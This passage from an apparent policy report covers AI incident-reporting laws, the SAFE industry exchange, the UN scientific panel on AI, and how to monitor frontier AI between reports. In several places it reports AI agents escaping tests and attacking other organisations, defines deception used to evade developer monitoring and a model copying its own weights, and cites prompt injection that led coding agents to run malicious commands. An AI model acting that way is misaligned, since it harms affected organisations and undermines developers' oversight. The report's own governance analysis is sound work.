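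In that later work CSET argued for compulsory reporting of all incidents and near misses, however minor. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), propose starting with a duty to report only narrowly defined, severe events and leaving the rest to voluntary reports. They fear that a broad duty would bring in many poor reports and encourage superficial compliance. A broad duty would catch small harms that add up, such as slightly biased advice given to a million people. But an agency with a handful of staff could not read a report on every wrong chatbot answer, so the narrower duty seems the more practical start, provided somebody reviews the threshold.

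### The duties now in law

Governments have so far chosen narrow duties. The table sets out the main ones.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | National market surveillance authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
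| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, which under the Code include serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; under the Code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and otherwise as above |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
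| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Illegal content | The responsible authorities | Promptly |

Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as similar to California's. South Korea had adopted a reporting duty by November 2025, according to Wei and Heim.

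California's definition is the one most likely to spread within the United States, since New York dropped its own version in favour of it. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
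- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

CalMatters reports that the law covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophes, which is right except for the fourth case, which requires no actual harm. An agent that escaped its developer's control and broke into another company without hurting anyone could still fall outside all four cases. So could the theft of a model's weights, until somebody used them to injure people. The European Code of Practice is broader here, because its category of cybersecurity breaches includes the theft of weights and a model copying its own weights to an outside computer.

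The deadlines for reporting AI incidents are long for software. A government has 24 hours to notify WHO once it has assessed a health event, while a developer in California normally has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. A company needs time to find out what its model did, but Wei and Heim suggest that it could file an early notice and amend it later. The Code of Practice takes this approach, asking for a first report, regular updates until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

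### What is in force and what the public can see

China's measures, which took effect in August 2023, were written to control content, including political speech, so officials learn little about AI accidents from the reports made under them. Since November 2025, a separate regulation has required network operators to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. It would cover some break-ins by AI agents, because it applies whatever the cause.

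In the EU, providers of general-purpose models have had a duty to report incidents since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary Code, but Meta refused. Meta must still report "without undue delay" by law, but the Code's fixed deadlines don't apply to it. Article 73 depends on rules for high-risk systems that the EU has postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

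SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In places without such laws, the companies that run most of the world's AI systems have no AI-specific duty to report failures.

None of these laws creates a running public list of incidents. The European Commission has published a reporting template, but the AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish completed reports. California exempts reports from its public records law, but California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether companies have reported many incidents or none. That office must also accept reports from the public, so California has two of CSET's three reporting routes.

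California may soon widen its duty to report AI incidents. On 18 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He also asked for proposals on outside evaluators and an emergency "kill switch", two ideas from a bill he had vetoed in 2024. The state published its recommendations on 18 November, and *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents them as next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. They still need legislation. Varona reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) that they are meant to close a gap in federal oversight.

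That gap persists because Congress has not passed a bill creating a general duty to report AI incidents. In 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed a public database of voluntary reports on AI security and safety incidents, but their bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Robusto (2025), in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, urged the next Congress to set up a voluntary national hub. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a centre for sharing information on AI security threats. Gailmard and colleagues consider this a useful first step that falls short of incident reporting. Federal rules require reports on self-driving car crashes but don't cover general-purpose models.

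Leaving AI incident reporting to the states exposes developers to overlapping rules. This problem already exists in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. New York chose California's definition, which will spare developers some of this duplication, but they will still have to meet two deadlines for the same event.

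### SAFE: the industry's proposal

On 4 August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed their own voluntary system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the draft, which came from the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia had launched the alliance days after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft.

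According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), SAFE members would report three kinds of event: an AI system gets into another party's system without authorisation, it breaches confidential information, or it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. None of these requires an injury, so the draft covers much of what SB 53 leaves out. Under the proposed deadlines reported by Cybersecurity Dive, companies would warn customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours and report to the exchange within four business days. They would publish a preliminary report within 30 days, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints".

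The exchange would keep the original reports confidential. Its analysts would look for failures that recur across companies and use them to develop advice, tests and detection rules for others to use. The exchange could publish these where appropriate. The draft calls for neutral governance, with no single vendor in control. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers".

All this was still a proposal in September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed SAFE as a current request for comments. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs the alliance. More than 100 organisations belong to it, including Microsoft and Amazon. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not members. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity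 policy, told a conference that hundreds of companies were waiting for approval. He also conceded that commercial pressures would always make some members wonder whether sharing was good for them.

SAFE's main weakness is the absence of those four companies, since they develop many of the leading models and hold the logs needed to explain an incident. A customer could report what an agent did on its network but might not know why. The largest developers have another channel, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) separates the formal reporting of incidents from voluntary exchanges, such as a developer briefing officials on a new capability or on early test results. Those exchanges are a poor substitute for a duty to report because companies choose what to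 say in them.

### Liability, secrets and the aviation bargain

Companies have several reasons not to report incidents. A frank account of a failure could become evidence in a lawsuit, and details of a model's training could reveal trade secrets. Developers may also worry that sharing safety information with competitors could violate antitrust law. Wei and Heim note that fear of liability is among the most common reasons people in other fields give for not reporting. In one survey, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report. Some firms keep fewer records because of the risk of litigation, which leaves investigators with less to find even if a law later compels disclosure.

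The usual model for addressing these fears is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the Linux Foundation cites as an example for SAFE. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate aviation. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to a public database. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, agrees not to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes. It also waives the penalty for many accidental violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s.

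In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN development official, describes reporting an incident of his own to NASA. He flew into restricted airspace because another radio call had drowned out the part of a controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". No harm resulted, but the same confusion could have killed someone on another day. He reported it because NASA had no interest in blaming him and the report limited his punishment.

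Accascina thinks SAFE lacks an equivalent of NASA, because companies would build and run it and the draft includes no international public body. He wants reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default, with narrow exceptions that someone other than the affected company can review. Otherwise, developers outside the membership would keep making mistakes that members already understood. The proposal for a preliminary public report within 30 days would partly achieve this, but companies could cite "legal constraints" to withhold almost anything their lawyers object to.

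SAFE also can't protect its members from legal consequences, which is the other half of the aviation bargain. A private exchange can promise confidentiality, but it can't stop a regulator from fining a member or a court from demanding documents. Only legislation or an agreement with regulators could do that. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an expert review from 2025, mentions confidentiality and limited immunity among the incentives that other industries use. SB 53 adopted confidentiality but left companies open to lawsuits.

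Immunity for a developer would also be harder to defend than immunity for a pilot. Pilots risk their own lives and gain little from breaking a rule by accident, whereas an AI company may have saved money or won customers by skipping a precaution. A compromise could protect the report itself but still allow victims to sue using evidence they obtained elsewhere. Companies would then have one less reason to stay silent, but they couldn't escape responsibility by reporting an incident.

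Even a good bargain may not attract reports. The American rail industry copied ASRS, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would do better, because developers compete fiercely and have almost no trade unions. In aviation, unions help to run some of the other reporting schemes. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina, also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a stray aircraft on radar whether or not its pilot reports it, while the public learned of the agents' escapes in 2026 only when companies chose to disclose them.

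## From proposals to a United Nations scientific panel on AI

While legislators argued over which AI failures companies should report, governments were setting up groups of scientists to assess the technology as a whole. The first came out of a British summit in November 2023 and has published an interim report and two full editions. The second is the UN Panel. The advisers who proposed it also wanted governments to share serious AI incidents in a forum alongside it, but the resolution that created the panel and the forum did not include incident sharing.

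### The International AI Safety Report

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration. The participants also backed a plan for a report on what scientists know about the safety of the most capable AI systems. Britain commissioned the report and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, to chair it.

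The participating governments, the EU and the UN each nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. Panel members comment on the drafts, but Bengio and the researchers who write the text decide what goes in, and they don't need any government's approval. Britain's AI Security Institute supplies the secretariat.

An interim version by 75 experts appeared in May 2024, before a second summit, in Seoul. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, before a summit in Paris. The second, by more than 100 experts, appeared in February 2026, before a summit in New Delhi. The team also issued two short updates in late 2025, because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. All the editions cover general-purpose AI and concentrate on its risks, with little about its benefits.

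The arrangement produces detailed reports quickly, but it has limited political backing. Only about 30 countries nominate advisers, and the work depends on Britain continuing to staff it. In February 2026 TIME reported that the United States had declined to back the second edition.

### What the Advisory Body proposed

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. Its interim report that December listed the functions that international AI governance might need. One was to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses. For reporting, the advisers suggested taking inspiration from the IAEA's practices on nuclear safety and security and from WHO's disease surveillance. They didn't work out who would notify whom or how quickly.

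*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, was more cautious about institutions. The body compared seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's principles and the Bletchley declaration, and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. It made seven recommendations to close such gaps, starting with a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. It put off what it called "harder functions", including monitoring, verification, enforcement and emergency response, until the risks became more acute.

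The advisers named three precedents for the scientific panel: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), its counterpart for biodiversity, and the UN committee that assesses research on the effects of atomic radiation. The radiation committee deals with a nuclear subject but has no role in accident notification. The advisers thought none of the three suited AI well enough to copy.

The proposed panel would have issued three kinds of publication. An annual report would survey AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. Quarterly digests would cover uses of AI that could help poorer countries develop. Ad hoc reports would deal with emerging issues, "in particular the emergence of new risks". The advisers also hoped the UN could offer a "safe harbour" where researchers from rival companies and countries would share their findings.

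In the plan of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, only one line about the policy dialogue still reflected the IAEA and WHO models. Governments would meet twice a year and could, among other things, voluntarily tell one another about major AI incidents that had strained or overwhelmed their agencies. The Advisory Body also suggested workshops on thresholds for tracking and reporting incidents, so it recognized that these still had to be defined.

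This would have been a weak reporting system. An incident that happened the day after one meeting could have waited about six months for the next, which is soon enough for drawing lessons but too late for a warning. The threshold would have excluded near misses and anything a competent agency handled well. To report an incident, a minister would have had to admit in front of other governments that the country's agencies couldn't cope. Still, the system would have put incidents on the agenda of a universal body, and governments could have built on that.

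### Government approval or independent authors

The Advisory Body wanted the panel's findings to be independent. This raised the question of whether scientists should publish on their own authority or ask governments to approve what they write, which climate scientists had also faced in the 1980s.

Volunteer scientists write the IPCC's long assessments, and delegates from its 195 member governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can refuse wording that the underlying chapters don't support, but delegates can keep accurate statements out. At a session in Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although these stayed in the full report. In return, a government that has approved the summary can't easily dismiss it at the next climate conference. The most recent cycle of reports ran from 2015 to 2023.

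Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) applied this to AI in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They doubted that one body could provide both legitimacy and speed, and proposed two. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, which would involve governments deeply, cover a broad range of subjects and take several years per cycle. Independent scientists would separately publish an annual report on the risks of the most advanced systems, much as Bengio's team was already doing. Pouget and colleagues warned against a scientist-led panel under UN auspices, which might weaken its findings on risk and still lack the legitimacy that governments' participation brings.

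Robert Trager, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, joined Morse and Lall in advising on the UN's first draft of the panel's terms. Their submission, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), recommended that the panel's work be objective, technocratic and free of political or value-laden judgements. They pointed out that the draft's call for "timely and adaptive outputs" set the panel apart from most scientific panels, whose subjects move slowly.

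The pace of AI is the best argument against line-by-line approval. If the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will double at least 12 times during a seven-year IPCC cycle, and a summary that took that long would describe systems nobody used any more. But most of an IPCC cycle goes on writing and several rounds of review, and the approval session lasts only a week or two. A UN panel could in principle have written quickly and still submitted a short summary to governments for approval. Line-by-line approval would have been a more serious problem for the content, since the governments with most at stake in a finding about frontier AI are the same few that host the companies.

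### From the proposal to resolution 79/325

Governments agreed to create the panel and the dialogue when they adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations on the details, which took several months according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, without a vote.

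The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) keeps the outline of the Advisory Body's plan but drops several of its mechanisms.

| Subject | Advisory Body, 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 30 to 50 at first, nominated by states or by themselves | 40, recommended by the Secretary-General after an open call and appointed by the Assembly |
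| Duration | 3 to 5 years at first, with a review by the Secretary-General | 3-year terms; the Assembly may decide on continuation when it reviews the Global Digital Compact |
| Main report | Annual | Annual, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Digests on development | Every quarter | None |
| New risks | Ad hoc reports | "Thematic briefs as it deems necessary" |
| Policy dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
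| Sharing of incidents | Voluntary, in the dialogue | No provision |
| Staff | A new AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support "within existing resources" |
| Money | No separate budget proposed for the panel | Voluntary contributions, which must be public |
| Military AI | Civilian focus for the AI office | Outside the scope of both bodies |

The resolution lists seven subjects for the Global Dialogue, including safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source models, and "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight". The list does not include incidents. The closest provision is a general invitation to share "best practices and lessons learned", under which a government could choose to describe an incident.

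The final text also dropped the call for timely and adaptive outputs. It requires one annual report "including thematic briefs", which could mean that a brief is a chapter of the annual report or a separate publication. The Panel treats briefs as separate, describing them as an addition to the annual report. That is a generous reading of the clause, but it gives the Panel its only way to publish quickly, and the freedom to decide when a brief is necessary is useful to a 40-member group.

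The exclusion of military AI became stricter during the negotiations. In June 2025 the draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) excluded it from the resolution's subject. By 17 July the draft also excluded it from the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that wording.

The UN Panel has also applied this exclusion to military misuse of chemistry and biology, but the Panel still covers what private groups might do with AI in those fields. This boundary could be hard to apply during an incident. If an AI agent breaks into a power company's network, investigators may need weeks to find out whether a criminal, a foreign army or a faulty test was responsible. Until then, nobody can be certain whether the event falls within the Panel's mandate.

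### Forty members and two votes against

The open call drew more than 2,600 applications. Guterres presented his list of 40 nominees in early February 2026, and the Assembly appointed them later that month by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington.

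The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. But the Panel has no power to dictate anything. The US government may have worried more about how other countries would use its findings. A national regulator that wants to restrict an American product will find it easier to cite a UN panel than a think tank. The vote also matters in practice because most of the information the Panel wants belongs to American companies.

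The members come from 37 countries. The resolution allows no more than two from any country, and only the United States, China and Germany have two. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the Panel because the resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Most members are academics, but some, such as Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, work in industry.

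Industry members have knowledge that is otherwise hard to get, but they also have interests that could affect their impartiality. Every candidate must disclose any such financial, professional or personal interests and keep the disclosure up to date after appointment, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures. Members have the legal status of UN experts on mission, and each has promised not to take instructions from a government or anyone else.

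### Staff, money and control of the text

The Panel had full discretion over the content of its report, which does not represent the UN's views. No UN body or government reviews its findings before publication. On this point, governments chose the model of the *International AI Safety Report* over the IPCC's. Governments choose the Panel's members but can't edit what they write.

UN staff are still close to the work. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, headed by Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat. Nine officials from other parts of the UN served as rapporteurs for the first report, and three people from the United Nations University helped to edit and draft it. The three answer to the Panel on substance and to the university on administrative matters, and they must share their work with the secretariat. UN officials can therefore see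 and comment on drafts, although this is not a review.

Funding "within existing resources" was never likely to cover all this. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation set up by the founder of eBay, and its secretariat states that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without these donors. The acknowledgement doesn't give the amounts. The United States and China, whose companies build nearly all the leading models, are not among the donors listed.

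The resolution allows companies to give money too, as long as the contributions are public. No company openly gave money for the first report. A panel that needs donations every year has some incentive to avoid offending its donors, and readers can't judge how strong this incentive is without knowing who gave how much. A fixed budget from the UN would remove this problem but expose the panel to funding shortfalls, since member states often pay their UN dues late. When he launched the Panel's report on 1 July, Guterres spent the first part of his speech on the UN's cash shortage.

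### What the Panel cannot do

Resolution 79/325 does not give the Panel the power to demand data, inspect models or interview engineers, and it does not require member states to obtain information for the Panel. If an AI agent escaped from a test at a laboratory in California, the Panel could ask the company for the agent's logs. The company could refuse or send a summary approved by its lawyers, and the Panel would have no further recourse.

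The panel's task is to synthesise and analyse existing research. It may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. It doesn't receive notifications, keep a register of incidents or declare emergencies. Its co-chairs answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year, but these sessions don't give them new information.

The Panel's own report gives an example of the problems this lack of access causes. One promising safety technique trains a simple program on a model's internal activity to judge whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can check such a program only if the developer gives them deeper access to the model. The Panel can explain why that access matters, but it cannot secure it for itself or anyone else.

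The Panel's report also makes no recommendations. At the United Nations launch briefing, a journalist from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not advised governments on whether an international body should examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the Panel's work very political and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

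That is a good defence of the Panel's neutrality, and it fits the experience of the IPCC, where the phrase "policy-relevant" comes from. But Ressa added that the prescribing would happen the following week at the Global Dialogue. Governments set up the Dialogue as a place for themselves and others to exchange views, and the resolution gives it no power to prescribe, so it can't take the decisions that the scientists leave to governments.

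The Panel's future isn't secure either. The Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact in its 2027–28 session, in the middle of the members' first term, and may then decide whether the Panel continues.

### A report in six weeks

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, much faster than any IPCC report has been produced. By the end of June, it had held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half and the report included figures up to May.

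Members reviewed existing work, summarising nearly 400 sources across seven domains, from AI science to children's safety, and listed the questions on which they could not yet draw confident conclusions. They are to consult outside experts more widely later. The text shows signs of haste in places; the governance chapter, for example, refers readers to the wrong section for the discussion of testing. A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

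Accounts differ on how far the members agreed. Ressa described the findings as a floor, "the minimum we all agree on", because the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. The report's disclaimer is weaker, describing a broad consensus in which no member is expected to endorse every point. Either way, dropping government approval removes one source of caution, but the need for agreement among 40 people creates some too. A claim that alarmed 30 members but didn't convince the other ten would probably have been softened or left out.

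The Carnegie paper had warned of roughly this outcome, and the evidence so far is mixed. The Panel's language has hardly been diluted, since its summary says that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". On legitimacy, 117 governments voted for the members, but the United States, which has the most influence over frontier AI, voted against. An approval session might have given the United States a reason to take part, or allowed it to delete parts of the text.

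The UN Panel's report and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are not independent opinions. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN Panel cites the earlier report for several of its main points on governance, including the evidence dilemma. The UN Panel's report covers a broader subject, with chapters on agriculture, language and education, and the panel has members from countries that had no part in the earlier work.

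### What the preliminary report found on governance

The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, ranging from binding laws to companies' voluntary commitments. Most operate at the level of the individual company. Together they don't form a system, and few include a way to measure whether they work in practice. Some have no measures at all, while others count only inputs, such as money spent or people trained. A company could therefore meet all its commitments without anybody knowing whether its products had become safer. The Panel listed the effectiveness of governance as one of the areas where its own evidence was thin, and this applies equally to incident reporting.

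The Panel argued that evaluators should test the whole system in use, including the model's tools, users and surroundings. A model that behaves well in a test may behave differently once it can open files and run commands. In one study the Panel cites, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents would read, and the agents ran the malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. Testing the model alone, without documents or code to read or the ability to run commands, would have missed the problem. Tests of one agent at a time also can't detect problems that may arise when many agents interact.

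This is why the Panel attaches importance to what it calls continuous measurement, or tracking how a system behaves after release. It describes three sources of information:

- summaries of how people use a system, which developers can compile without identifying anyone
- incident reports
- accounts from users of what happened to them

Companies have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, so their usage summaries can't be compared. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't see what people do with the copies. The Panel mentions Europe's coming duty to report and the public incident databases, and it considers the growth of these databases consistent with established practice in other dangerous industries. It doesn't propose an international reporting system or assess how good the existing databases are.

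The Panel uses its strongest language for AI agents, calling them a "step change that demands action", because institutions built for software with a person in charge don't fit systems that can cause harm with no identifiable person involved. It wants rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting to take account of who controlled the agent at the time. That can be hard to establish, because an agent may run on one company's model, through a second company's software, with a third company's password, and any of the three could reasonably expect another to file the incident report.

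Human oversight was another weak point. Laws and company policies often call for it but don't define it in measurable terms, such as how quickly a person must be able to stop a system or which actions must be reversible. Adding a reviewer at every step doesn't necessarily help, so the Panel would assign people to the tasks with the most uncertainty or ethical weight, and to those where software cannot yet check the result.

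Some of this comes close to making recommendations, which the Panel isn't supposed to do. The Panel calls continued discussion between frontier developers, governments and scientists "critical", describes the existing summits, standards bodies and industry forums as partial and ad hoc, and names a UN-based platform as "one promising option". Because the UN hosts the Panel, that last suggestion deserves some scepticism. But the Panel's description of existing venues is fair. The Frontier Model Forum includes only companies, and the summits have different hosts, guests and subjects each time.

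### The first Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside AI for Good, a larger UN conference. The United Nations expected more than 30 of the Panel's 40 members to attend. Governments had had the report for less than a week, so most ministries had little time to read it and no time to form a considered position.

The resolution provides for a plenary open to states, companies, researchers and civil society, with a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the Panel's report, and discussions by theme. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Governments don't negotiate the summary, so it can record a delegation's call for better monitoring or incident reporting, but it doesn't commit any delegation to act on it.

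A minister at a meeting like this could use a speech to describe a failure in a hospital or power grid. But without an incident clause, no form would ensure that the account included the facts other countries needed, and no office has the job of checking it or passing it on. The account would not be confidential either, and the companies concerned might be in the room. The nuclear and health systems each have a restricted channel for early or sensitive information, whereas the Dialogue was designed to be open.

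Governments could ask the Panel for a brief on incidents without changing the resolution. The Panel has said it will take account of what comes out of the Dialogue and is ready to accept new tasks from member states. Its list of planned briefs was open-ended and at that stage included subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but not incidents.

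The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Its mandate is slightly stronger than that of the first. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, which would be the best opportunity for a government to ask for the incident clause back.

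## Monitoring AI between annual reports

When a scientific panel reports only once a year, governments rely on increasingly outdated information between reports. One way to fill this gap is a watching brief, a mandate to monitor the most capable AI systems continuously and report when something changes, but not to regulate them.

### How far behind an annual report falls

Suppose that when an annual report appears, AI agents can complete software tasks that take a skilled person one hour. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months, they will manage two-hour tasks after four months, four-hour tasks after eight, and eight-hour tasks by the time the next report appears.

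The rate comes mostly from METR, an American research organisation that times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the length of task a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using an 80 per cent success rate. Four months is a reasonable middle value, but the result is sensitive to this choice.

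| Time between reports | Growth if length doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives a growth rate nearer the slow end, a little more than threefold in a year. It found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. None of these figures measures danger, since an agent that can work eight times as long on software is not eight times as harmful. Results on METR's tasks also provide little evidence about work that cannot be scored automatically.

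An annual report is also out of date when it appears. The UN Panel's July report included figures up to May, so a minister who consults it the following April will be using data that is eleven months old. If task length doubled every four months, it would have grown nearly sevenfold in that time.

Steady growth is easier to handle than sudden change, because a reader can extrapolate from an old figure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that new models had abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. A government could not have predicted that increase from the previous year's trend.

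### What the brief would contain

No single measurement describes frontier AI, so a watching brief would combine several kinds of evidence, each of which fails in its own way.

| Input | Who holds the data | How often it changes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Developers, government institutes, independent testers | With each major model | Models reach the top of the test, or recognise that it is a test |
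| Computing capacity | Chip makers, cloud companies, data-centre owners | Over months | Capacity doesn't reveal what its owner is using it for |
| Deployment | Developers and their business customers | Daily | Companies' internal use and downloaded copies stay out of sight |
| Safeguard tests | Developers and the testers they admit | With each model or safeguard update | A pass applies to one version and to the attacks someone tried |
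| Incident counts | Companies, regulators and public databases | Daily | Counts rise with use and publicity as well as with danger |
| Expert forecasts | Survey organisations and forecasting platforms | With each survey | Experts can share the same mistaken assumption |

Computing capacity looks like the most solid of these, since data centres are hard to hide. EU law also uses computing as a measure, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But developers increasingly improve models after initial training, partly by letting them use more computing power to work through each answer. Two models with the same initial training can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do, and a register of large training runs would not show the difference.

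Global deployment figures can obscure large differences between countries. The *International AI Safety Report* put weekly users of leading systems at at least 700 million in early 2026. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but the share was probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A health ministry in one of those regions can learn very little about AI use in its own hospitals from a global total.

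Part of the difficulty with safeguard tests is deciding what to publish. A bulletin that explains how testers defeated a model's protections helps governments judge the risk but also helps attackers repeat the method. The usual compromise would be to publish the result and send the method only to the developer and to officials who need it.

Forecasts are most useful as a record of what experts expected. Bengio, Clare and their colleagues used work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe possible futures. The institute concluded in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If agents can do something in spring that most experts had not expected until the following year, that is worth reporting even if the forecasts were poor.

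A small permanent staff would have to maintain all this, because the UN Panel's members have other jobs. The staff would also have to be selective. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists 1,600 risks, according to the Global Observatory, and nobody could update that many entries every month. For a few dozen measures, the staff could record the latest value, when it was observed, who supplied it, their confidence in it, and the range they expect next time.

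In a hypothetical case, the staff expect the best model to solve 30 to 40 per cent of a fixed set of hacking tasks by June, but in April a new model solves 70 per cent. The staff ask the developer whether the tasks were in the training data, and ask a government institute to repeat the test. If the institute gets a similar score, panel members decide whether to publish a two-page notice. If it gets 38 per cent, the staff keep the entry on file with both scores and an explanation. In months when nothing has changed, the staff should report that in the brief, since otherwise readers can't tell whether anyone checked.

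### A test that the models outgrew

METR's measurements show how quickly a good indicator can stop working. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026. In March, it evaluated an early version of the company's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, and could say only that the time horizon was "at least 16 hours". METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

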